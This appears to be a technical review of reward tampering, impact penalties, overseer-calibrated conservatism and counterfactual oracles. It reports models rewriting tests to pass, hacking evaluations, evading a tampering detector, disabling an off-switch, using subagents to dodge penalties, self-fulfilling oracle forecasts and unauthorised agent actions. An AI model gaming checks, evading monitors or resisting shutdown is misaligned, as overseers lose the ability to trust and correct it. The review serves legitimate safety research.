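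The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Agents trained on approval without decoupling collected apples until their route took them near a block, then threw or carried it. They maximised only the current rating, so they had no reason to seek out blocks. Most of the fall in tampering therefore came from short-sighted optimisation of approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than the agent with a secure reward, which sometimes disturbed the blocks without gaining from it. Compared with the secure-reward agent, the decoupled policy-gradient agent's return was about 7% lower and the decoupled Q-learning agent's was about 20% lower.

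These averages come from only two training runs per method. On a second apple-collecting task, all the approval agents tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. The approver had learned to discourage tampering, so this task is a poor test of decoupling. The decoupled policy-gradient agent reached at least 80% of the approver's return in each of 1,000 randomly generated small environments that satisfied the proof's assumption. The same agent without decoupling did so in 35% of them. The apple world doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption, so the low rate of tampering there is evidence that the method can tolerate some violations.

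The experiments don't measure how hard it would be to get good approval from people. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never takes, by predicting their consequences instead of watching them. Uesato and colleagues used a network as the approver, and it had already learned the task from a reward nobody could corrupt.

#### Why the detector failed

The detector caught every episode of tampering by a separate ordinary agent. But an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the same weakness in language models. Penalties prevented the kinds of reward hacking that a monitor detected, but the models still learned the kinds it missed. The paper proposes leaving the reward unchanged and using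 the monitor to steer unwanted behaviour into extra neurons, which the designers delete after training.

### Tampering by language models

Language models do learn to tamper when training rewards it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, with three and four billion parameters, to solve programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that tested their solutions, although no prompt suggested it. At first they often rewrote the tests, but their own code failed the new versions. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about 25 training steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements so that any program would pass. This pattern appeared in five runs of each model. The four-billion-parameter model kept solving easier problems honestly, so whether it tampered depended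 partly on how much reward honest work could earn.

Larger models sometimes corrupt their feedback without any training on the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models in a text version of an older set of grid worlds. One grid world rewards the agent for tomatoes that look watered, and includes a square that makes them all look watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the visible reward but 3.41 on the hidden measure of tomatoes actually watered. This is consistent with the model tampering with its inputs, but the prompt did not explain the task, so the model may not have known it was doing anything wrong.

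In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models ordinary research tasks without suggesting that they cheat. The models hacked the evaluation in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, where they controlled much of the evidence for their own results, and in 2.9% of attempts at narrower programming tasks. In one task, every model that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. Some of the hacks only exploited a badly chosen metric and were not tampering. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping metrics out of the agent's reach, which physically blocks the channel but does not remove the incentive to tamper.

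*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of decoupling in language models. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the model still graded itself but an external measure set the reward, its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Decoupling the grade from the reward therefore removed the inflation that training had caused and left ordinary overconfidence. But this depends on an external measure that the model cannot corrupt, and decoupled approval is meant for cases where no such measure exists.

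No published work appears to have trained a language model with Uesato and colleagues' separation between the action taken and the action asked about. One difficulty is that asking about an output can have the same effects as using it. Rating a program by its tests requires running it, and in Wu and Tang's setting, running the program overwrites the tests. A decoupled version would need a supervisor who could judge the code without executing it. With a chatbot, even reading an output may have the same effect as using it. A user has to read a manipulative reply to rate it, so the reply can influence the rating even if the chatbot only asked about it.

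## Penalising change: impact measures from grid worlds to language models

Closing a causal channel does not prevent side effects. Impact measures address them by charging the agent for how much it changes the world, or what remains possible in it, whether or not the change raises its reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward for a step as

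$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, which the world would be in under some reference course of events. The function $d$ measures how far the real state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty ($\lambda$ in other papers).

Impact measures penalise irreversible changes rather than banning them because some tasks require such changes. An agent crossing a room can walk round a vase and lose only a little time, but making an omelette requires breaking eggs. A ban would prevent both the broken vase and the omelette. A well-chosen penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase, but not the large reward for the omelette.

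### Measuring what is still possible

The simplest measure counts how many things have changed. It treats a box pushed across the room like a box wedged in a corner, although nobody can get the wedged box out again. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure which states the agent can still reach. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

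where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount of at most 1. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, reachability is the probability of ever getting there.

Let $x$ now be the real state and $b$ the baseline state. One possible penalty is the unreachability of the baseline state, $1 - R(x; b)$. This takes its maximum value after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking another ninety-nine. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the loss over all $n$ states $y$ in the environment:

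$$d_{\text{RR}}(x; b) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y} \max\{0,\; R(b; y) - R(x; y)\}$$

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed, replaces the states with $m$ auxiliary reward functions:

$$d_{\text{AU}}(x; b) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|V_i(x) - V_i(b)\big|$$

$V_i(x)$ is the most of the $i$-th auxiliary reward that the agent could collect starting from $x$. The auxiliary rewards need not be related to the task. Because of the absolute value, the agent is penalised for becoming either more or less able to earn them, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses.

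Suppose a room holds ten vases, which the agent can break but not mend, and nothing else in the room can change. The three measures then give different penalties:

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, with one goal per vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

The first broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so relative reachability penalises it heavily and the last few very little. Attainable utility penalises each broken vase equally, but only because the designer chose ten auxiliary goals that each reward keeping one vase intact. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value most, and perhaps learning those weights from human feedback. Weighting states this way brings back some of the work of specifying values that the penalty was meant to avoid.

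A later variant by Krakovna and others rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, relative to how well it could have completed them from the baseline state. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, note that this is equivalent to relative reachability in deterministic environments.

### What the agent is compared with

The most obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show its flaw. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, while the agent earns a reward for walking to a goal square, which it can reach just as quickly without touching the sushi. Once the customer has eaten, the world can never return to its starting state, so agents penalized by relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt. The paper calls this interference, because the agent prevents a change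 that it had no part in.

The inaction baseline, which compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, removes this incentive, since the customer eats in both cases. It has a different fault, which appears in a second grid world where the belt carries a vase towards its end. The vase will fall and break there unless the agent takes it off, which earns a reward of 50. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. This is called offsetting, and here it undoes the result the designer wanted.

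The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. After the rescue, the vase is off the belt in both the real state and the baseline state, so putting it back does not reduce the penalty. However, comparing only the next states would miss delayed effects. If an agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact in the next state, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate both states forward, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compare what happens along the way.

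With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility produced the desired behaviour in both conveyor-belt worlds and in a third world, where the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner. Unreachability failed in the third world with every baseline, because the safer route also moves the box irreversibly and so incurs the same penalty.

These were favourable tests. The agents learned from tables instead of neural networks, and a perfect simulator computed what would happen if they did nothing. The researchers also tuned $\beta$ separately for every penalty and every world, keeping the value that did best on a hidden score of the desired behaviour. A designer who had that score could train on it directly. The results show that a suitable $\beta$ exists in each world, but not that someone without the score could find it.

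#### When doing nothing is the wrong comparison

The stepwise baseline also fails in situations that these grid worlds do not include. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing at any moment, the car crashes, so the baseline always includes a crash and the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. A baseline of following the road would work better, but someone has to define such a baseline for each task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider safe baselines an open problem for any task that needs continuous control.

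Simulating inaction also causes problems. If an agent jumps, the simulation has it do nothing afterwards, so it cannot prepare to land and the jump looks worse than it is. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead.

They also point out that some offsetting is useful. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. The agent should undo what it did on the way to its goal, such as opening a door, but not what follows from reaching the goal, such as a vase being safe. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to tell these apart. The consequences of the task are downstream of the goal state, so the agent should leave them alone, but it can reverse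 its other effects. They do not have an equivalent for tasks that earn reward gradually and have no single goal state.

The measure also affects whether an agent lets people switch it off. In another grid world, the agent could disable a switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, except those whose penalty used discounted or undiscounted unreachability. Agents also penalized for gaining options left it alone. Disabling the switch keeps open options that a shutdown would have closed, so only a penalty on gains discourages it.

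### The barging game with a fast path

Two additions to the barging game show how a penalty differs from a path-specific objective. Each step now costs 0.1, and there is a new fast path to the ice cream that pays 5 and ends the game. An agent taking the fast path knocks the person into the river as it passes, but its reward there doesn't depend on where the person is. In the last column of the table, the agent pays $\lambda$ once for changing the person's position:

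| Plan | Reward | Path-specific score, person held on the path | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fast path | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 − λ |
| Barge, then short way | 9.8 | −0.2, and no ice cream | 9.8 − λ |

The path-specific agent takes the fast path, and the person ends up in the river. The objective forbids only gains that come through the person's position, and the fast path gives a reward of 5 wherever the person stands. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the fast path makes the person's position unstable.

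The penalized agent barges until $\lambda$ exceeds 8.9, and then takes the long way. It never takes the fast path, because the penalty for knocking the person in is $\lambda$ on either route and barging earns a larger reward. A designer who starts with a high $\lambda$ and gradually lowers it will therefore see the agent switch directly from harmless behaviour to deliberately pushing the person.

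The right weight also depends on the baseline. The stepwise baseline applies the penalty $\lambda$ once. The inaction baseline applies it at every step while the person is in the river, so barging and then taking the short way incurs a total penalty of $2\lambda$, and the agent stops choosing that route once $\lambda$ passes 4.45.

Both methods require the designer to name the variable to protect and choose a baseline. The path-specific objective also needs a simulator, while this penalty needs a weight that grows with the reward at stake. If the ice cream were worth ten times as much on every route, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 89.9. With a general measure such as relative reachability, the designer doesn't have to name the person's position, because a person who can't climb out of the river makes many states unreachable. But the designer still needs a weight and a baseline, and the person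 counts for no more than anything else the agent might change irreversibly.

The designer can also combine the two methods by computing the reward as if the person stayed on the path and subtracting $\lambda$ if the agent actually moves them. Barging then no longer opens the way to the reward of 9.8, so the penalty has a smaller gain to outweigh. The agent's best alternative to the long way is the fast path at $4.9 - \lambda$, so any weight above 4 protects the person.

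### A learned penalty in SafeLife

The grid worlds above are small enough for a program to list every state. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much larger test and argued that impact measures needed more research before they could work at that scale. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. The levels contain fragile green patterns that the task reward ignores, and most agents disrupt them.

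Comparing reachability between all pairs of states is impossible here, because there are billions of states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary reward, which the agent learned in three stages:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, and an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input) learns to summarise each screen as one number.
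2. That number becomes the auxiliary reward. Over a million steps, a second network learns $Q_{\text{aux}}(s,a)$, an estimate of how much auxiliary reward the agent can collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$.
3. The agent trains for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus a penalty, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.001 to 0.1:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\big|Q_{\text{aux}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

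The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, so this is a stepwise baseline. The auxiliary reward protects green cells, although nobody chose it for that purpose. Turner and colleagues suspect that this happens because destroying a pattern reduces what the agent can achieve under many goals, including an arbitrary one.

They scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where those cells would have been without the agent's interference. Disturbing one pattern adds about 4 to the score. The table compares the penalized agent with one that the same algorithm, PPO, trained on the task reward alone:

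| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher than PPO's |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower than PPO's |
| Build grey patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal to PPO's |

The method did worst at removing red cells and at building among many green ones. On both tasks, a cruder penalty that counted cells differing from the start caused fewer side effects, though it earned less reward. Little changes on those levels unless the agent changes it, so the crude penalty was almost the same as the side-effect score. On the levels where new cells kept appearing, comparing cells with the start became useless, and the agent trained with the crude penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. The learned penalty has its clearest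 advantage on those levels.

The autoencoder may matter less than the penalty. When Turner and colleagues replaced it with a random function of the screen, the agent still caused 48% fewer side effects than PPO on the changing levels and earned the same reward as with the autoencoder. On the other tasks, the random function made little difference.

#### How stable the results were

The benefit varied a good deal. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, agents with the same settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28%, while earning 98% of its reward. Turner's post on the paper, also titled *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, reports large differences between sets of randomly generated levels. In the main comparison, the researchers tested each agent on the eight levels it had trained on. Agents caused more side effects when there were more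 levels, but the penalized agents still caused fewer than PPO, even when every episode took place on a new level.

In SafeLife, the method worked well with one auxiliary reward but poorly with four or eight. This contradicts the reasoning behind the method, which is that more auxiliary rewards should give a fuller picture of what the agent has made possible or impossible. More rewards had also helped in earlier grid worlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference. The penalty also seemed to help the agent learn its main task faster, so it may have guided the agent as well as restrained it.

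The weight had a narrow useful range. At a final $\lambda$ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Turner concluded that the method had scaled more easily than expected, but remained "somewhat pessimistic" about using impact penalties directly on artificial general intelligence. A later note on the post warns against reading a reward function as a specification of the agent's goals, because reward only shapes the network during training.

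### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language models and let the weight adjust itself. Their method leaves the model's training alone. At each step, the main model proposes several actions and gives each a score $U(s,a)$, and one of the options is a cautious baseline action $a_0$. A panel of weaker models, the overseers, scores the same options. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the baseline action:

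$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The system carries out the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t \Delta(s,a)$. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$, such as 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ is the step size. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\eta$ is 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful action, so if the weight stays roughly level, about one action in twenty is harmful.

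The guarantee follows from this bookkeeping. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first $t+1$ actions is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the baseline action. Any excess of harm over the target pushes the weight up. Once it reaches $\bar\lambda$, the system does nothing harmful until the weight has come down again. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary has arranged.

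It also assumes that the baseline action is harmless, that the system learns how much harm each action did, and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline. If they gave a harmful action exactly the same scores as the baseline, its penalty would be zero, and increasing the penalty's weight could not prevent it. The bound guarantees little over short runs, since the extra term shrinks only as actions accumulate. Overman and Bayati also say that a limit on the long-run rate of harm is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

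The penalty now measures how far the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for the baseline, in either direction, rather than what the agent can still achieve in the world. Suppose ten overseers each give the baseline 0.6 out of 1. A dangerous action that they each score at 0.3 has a penalty of 3, and so does an excellent one that they each score at 0.9.

#### Coding agents with planted vulnerabilities

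The main experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues with tests that check a fix. For each issue, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches at different levels of effort, and more effort meant a higher score $U$. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security vulnerability in the highest-effort patch. The lowest-effort patch was the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed every patch, and each copy saw only four random files from the project.

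The rate of vulnerable patches stayed close to the target, while the number of issues solved rose as the target loosened. The last column of the table gives a comparison that follows from the paper's figures. It is the share of issues a designer would solve by picking at random between the highest-effort and lowest-effort patches, in proportions that let through equally many vulnerabilities:

| Method | Vulnerable patches chosen | Issues solved | Solved by random picking |
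|---|---|---|---|
| Always the lowest-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the highest-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

At these three targets, the method solved between one and four more issues out of 300 than random picking would. The calibration worked as the theorem predicted, but the overseers did little to distinguish good patches from bad ones. A controller that corrects itself after every failure can hit its target even with poor overseers, by falling back on the baseline more often. The paper's other tests fit this reading. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the main model and a target of 5%, a single overseer kept the rate to 7.1%, compared with 4.7% for ten overseers. Four ways of choosing the baseline patch all came within 1.1 percentage points of a 10%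 target.

It adapted well when the researchers suddenly raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% for a hundred issues. The rate of vulnerable patches chosen was 6.1%, against a target of 5%. The rate was 18.2% for an alternative that adjusted the threshold for a majority vote.

The correction depends on someone finding out whether each chosen patch was vulnerable. The researchers knew this because they had planted the vulnerabilities. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors and limited delays in this information do little harm over a long run, but consistent errors can leave the true rate permanently above the target. An unnoticed vulnerability lowers the weight just as a safe patch would.

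#### Games and a comparison with a fixed weight

A second experiment used two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of games with labels for ethical violations such as lying and stealing. In one game, a target of 10% cut the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9% and the reward from 54 to 49. In the other, the same target cut the violation rate from 30% to 8.2% and the reward by about a quarter. The baseline action was the one Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged to involve the fewest violations. The system therefore already had an estimate of the violations in every option and could have penalized them directly.

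Overman and Bayati also compared their controller with a fixed weight, in a grid world where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. At nearly equal rates of harm, about 22.5% and 22.9% of steps, the agent with the adjustable weight earned a total reward of 70, and the agent with the fixed weight earned 62. In one winter trial, the fixed-weight agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row. The adjustable agent explored nearly twice as many squares but harmed 55 animals instead of 19, because it was using up the harm that its target allowed.

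### Side effects in office work

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often language models cause side effects when nobody has asked them to do harm. It gave eleven models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised. A program then replayed the model's actions and flagged every other change. Unlike an inaction baseline, this method doesn't count the requested change as a deviation.

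In a typical task, the user asks the model to reply to a customer's email about an outage. The model sends the reply, but also adds a comment to an internal ticket that the user never mentioned. In other tasks, the request is ambiguous. For example, the user asks the model to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two, and the model should ask which one before doing anything.

Models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and about half of these runs had effects visible outside the organisation. Ambiguous requests were the main cause. The models acted on 38.8% of them without asking, although they had instructions to ask. Of the runs that counted as successful, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, but this figure is inflated because the ambiguous tasks had no goal that a run could fail to meet. Among successful runs on the clear tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

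Success rates did not predict side effects. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each completed about 88% of tasks, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Newer models have replaced several of those tested. The benchmark records only whether a change was authorised, not how much harm it did.

*POLAR* (2026) is closer to the older reachability measures because it scores how far someone could undo a language model's actions. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full score, and one that people can only compensate for loses part of it. An action that irreversibly uses something up or has effects outside the system scores zero. However, reversibility doesn't show whether an action was authorised. Sending a customer the right email is as irreversible as sending the wrong one, so a penalty for irreversibility alone would discourage both equally.

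### Useful changes, and agents that act for the agent

A penalty on change can also prevent improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system running a chemical plant, with a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The system might choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty's weight eventually shuts the plant down, and lowering it allows more toxic waste. If the system found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, an impact penalty would discourage that too. The designer can define the measure to distinguish good changes from bad ones, but then has to specify values after all.

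This is hard to avoid because every action has countless effects on the world. Naiff and Goel recount Stuart Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth's motion, and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison. In a chaotic environment, even an ordinary movement can eventually alter the weather. A measure that counts all such effects rates every action as having an enormous impact, so the agent either does nothing or, if the penalty's weight is low enough, acts with little regard to it. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of individual sequences of events, which would average out much of this chaos.

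The weight is difficult to set safely by trial and error. The usual advice is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Both reviews warn that the range of weights at which the agent is useful but not harmful may be narrow, and Lindner and colleagues add that a designer lowering the weight in fixed steps might skip it. In the barging game with the fast path, no weight makes the agent take a middle course. Scaling the penalty by what the agent could achieve by doing nothing, as the original version of attainable utility preservation does, makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, but doesn't determine how large the penalty for a given change should be in units of the task reward.

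Another objection is that an agent could get round the penalty by building a second agent. Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the penalised agent itself can do. An agent penalised for becoming more powerful could therefore build a powerful subagent that it doesn't control, so that its own abilities hardly change while the subagent pursues the agent's goal. Persuading a person to do the work would have a similar effect. Naiff and Goel, again following Armstrong, conclude that this defeats penalties for gaining ability but not penalties for losing it, since the agent must still keep its own options open however powerful the subagent is.

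Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so it survives the direct form of the objection. But a sufficiently powerful agent could make drastic changes while keeping the ability to reverse them, and relative reachability would penalize it only slightly. Naiff and Goel consider measures less exposed if they track features of the world itself, such as air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of a stock exchange. These measures count changes in those features regardless of who causes them. A designer would need a very large number of features, perhaps billions, and would have to choose ones that stay the same when the agent behaves well.

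## An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. It affects the world only through the people who read its answers, which seems to make it safer than an agent that acts for itself. But if its reward depends on how well its answers match later events, it can gain by giving self-fulfilling answers. Everitt and colleagues imagine an oracle that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If investors trust the oracle enough, the company goes bankrupt and the oracle gets full reward for accuracy.

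Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed closing this channel by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. They pessimistically assume that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle from confinement, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would choose that answer, but their design, the counterfactual oracle, would gain nothing by doing so.

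### How the reward works

Each question goes through four steps:

1. People ask for the value of some quantity $F$, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives an answer, $o$.
2. With a small probability, a random process hides the answer from everyone. This is an erasure, written $E$.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
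4. If there is an erasure, an automatic system stores the answer, waits for the true value of $F$ and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

The reward is therefore

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of $F$. One such rule is the negative squared error, $-(F-o)^2$. With this rule, the expected reward is

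$$\mathbb{E}[R] = -P(E)\left[\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) + \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\big)^2\right]$$

After an erasure nobody has read $o$, so the mean and variance of $F$ don't depend on it, and neither does the probability of an erasure. The oracle can change only the last term, which is zero when $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, so its best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle gains nothing from a message that would persuade people to release it, because the message works only if someone reads it, and by then the oracle has shut down.

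Everitt and colleagues draw the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the second copy has an arrow to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first. This resembles a path-specific objective with "no answer" as the default action. A participant in the 2019 forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* suggested training on that objective directly. Because the oracle answers each question in a single step, erasing the answer is the only experiment needed to estimate the objective.

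### Forecasting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose undisturbed profits run from 0 to 25. If people read a forecast of a company's profit, the profit becomes 0.7 times its undisturbed value plus 0.6 times the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It took a company's name as input and learned only from erased answers.

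For a company with an undisturbed profit of 6, three forecasts lead to these results:

| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6, the counterfactual answer | 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 |
| 10.5, the self-consistent answer | 6 | 10.5 |

The self-consistent forecast $x$ solves $x = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6x$, which gives $4.2/0.4 = 10.5$. An oracle scored on what happens after publication would do best to announce 10.5, raising the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle answers 6, which still raises the profit to 7.8, but it gets no reward for this side effect.

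In training, the error fell to zero on erased answers but not on answers that people read. The set-up determines the size of the remaining error. For a company with undisturbed profit $u$, a perfectly trained oracle answers $u$, but the profit turns out to be $1.3u$ when people read the answer, so the error is $0.3u$. The average of $u^2$ over the whole numbers from 0 to 25 is 212.5, so the mean squared error on read answers is $0.09 \times 212.5 \approx 19.1$. This corresponds to a typical error of about 4.4, compared with an average undisturbed profit of 12.5.

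Whether this error matters depends on why people ask. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future dangers hope to prove the forecast false by acting on it. A counterfactual oracle reports the danger that would arise if nobody were warned, whereas an oracle scored on real events would lose reward for any warning that worked.

### Learning from erased answers only

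Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that the design is a form of supervised learning, in which a network learns to match its outputs to correct labels. The labels must arise independently of the network's output, training must continue while the system is in use, and training episodes must be selected at random after the network has answered. The random selection comes from Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Ordinary training data goes out of date and can contain accidental patterns that don't hold in use. If any question asked in use may become a training question, and the network can't tell which ones will, it can't behave well in training and badly in use.

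That guarantee covers the questions but not what happens after the oracle answers them. As noted in the forum discussion, once people read an answer, they are no longer in the world the oracle trained on. The company network receives the same inputs whether or not there is an erasure, but its error is zero in one case and 19.1 in the other.

Learning from erasures is also slow. If one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting a thousand training examples takes about 100,000 questions, and people go without an answer a thousand times. Participants in the forum discussion suggested training the oracle on existing data first and using erasures to keep it up to date. They also worried about the zero rewards in episodes without an erasure. These rewards don't change which answer is best on average, but a perfect answer also scores zero under a squared-error score, so the oracle could easily learn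 the wrong lesson from them. Skipping the training update in those episodes avoids the problem.

The automatic system must also be able to score the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. Everitt and colleagues note that an oracle asked how to secure a healthy climate in a hundred years would have to wait a century for its reward. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions and gave an example of how to widen the range of usable questions. People commit to funding two randomly chosen teams for a year if there is an erasure, and to comparing their results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. The best entries for this design asked the oracle to predict what people would produce if they did a difficult piece of work themselves, which they must do if there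 is an erasure.

In Holtman's own version, the oracle always shows its answer to users. It uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if they saw a blank screen instead, and chooses the answer that best describes that outcome. Because the erasures happen only in the planning model, the oracle must predict the effects of blank screens from data that contains none. Holtman suggests learning from times when people asked about something else. If they asked about one company and learned nothing about a second, the second company's profit shows what happens without a forecast. This fails if news about one company affects the others. Random erasures would supply the missing data directly, but users would sometimes get no answer.

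### Other oracles and the scoring system

The derivation assumes that an erasure leaves people without a forecast. Suppose they instead ask a second oracle about the same company. The second oracle answers 6, people read it, and the profit is 7.8. The first oracle's reward depends on that profit, so it learns to answer 7.8. When people read this answer, the profit rises to 8.88. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again after an erasure.

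A comment on Dai's post describes a version of the problem that no single user can prevent. Several groups might build their own oracles for the stock market, each with separate random erasures. When one oracle's answer is erased, investors still read the others, so the oracles learn from one another's effects. Suppose there are two oracles, and either forecast alone has the full effect on profits. Each oracle then learns to answer 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast, and both approach 10.5. The manipulative forecast returns even though neither oracle ever gains from its own influence. The comment proposes that all the groups share one source of randomness, so that all the answers are erased together.

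The design also depends on a scoring system that the oracle can't corrupt. This is the tampering problem again, made harder because people have promised not to look at the answer after an erasure, so they can't check whether it contained an attack on the scorer. Dai's post proposed keeping the answer in a protected store and computing a simple distance between it and the label. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the scorer is still a physical system, and that making it hard to hack doesn't stop the oracle from searching for ways to hack it. Others replied that gradient descent would not favour such a search.

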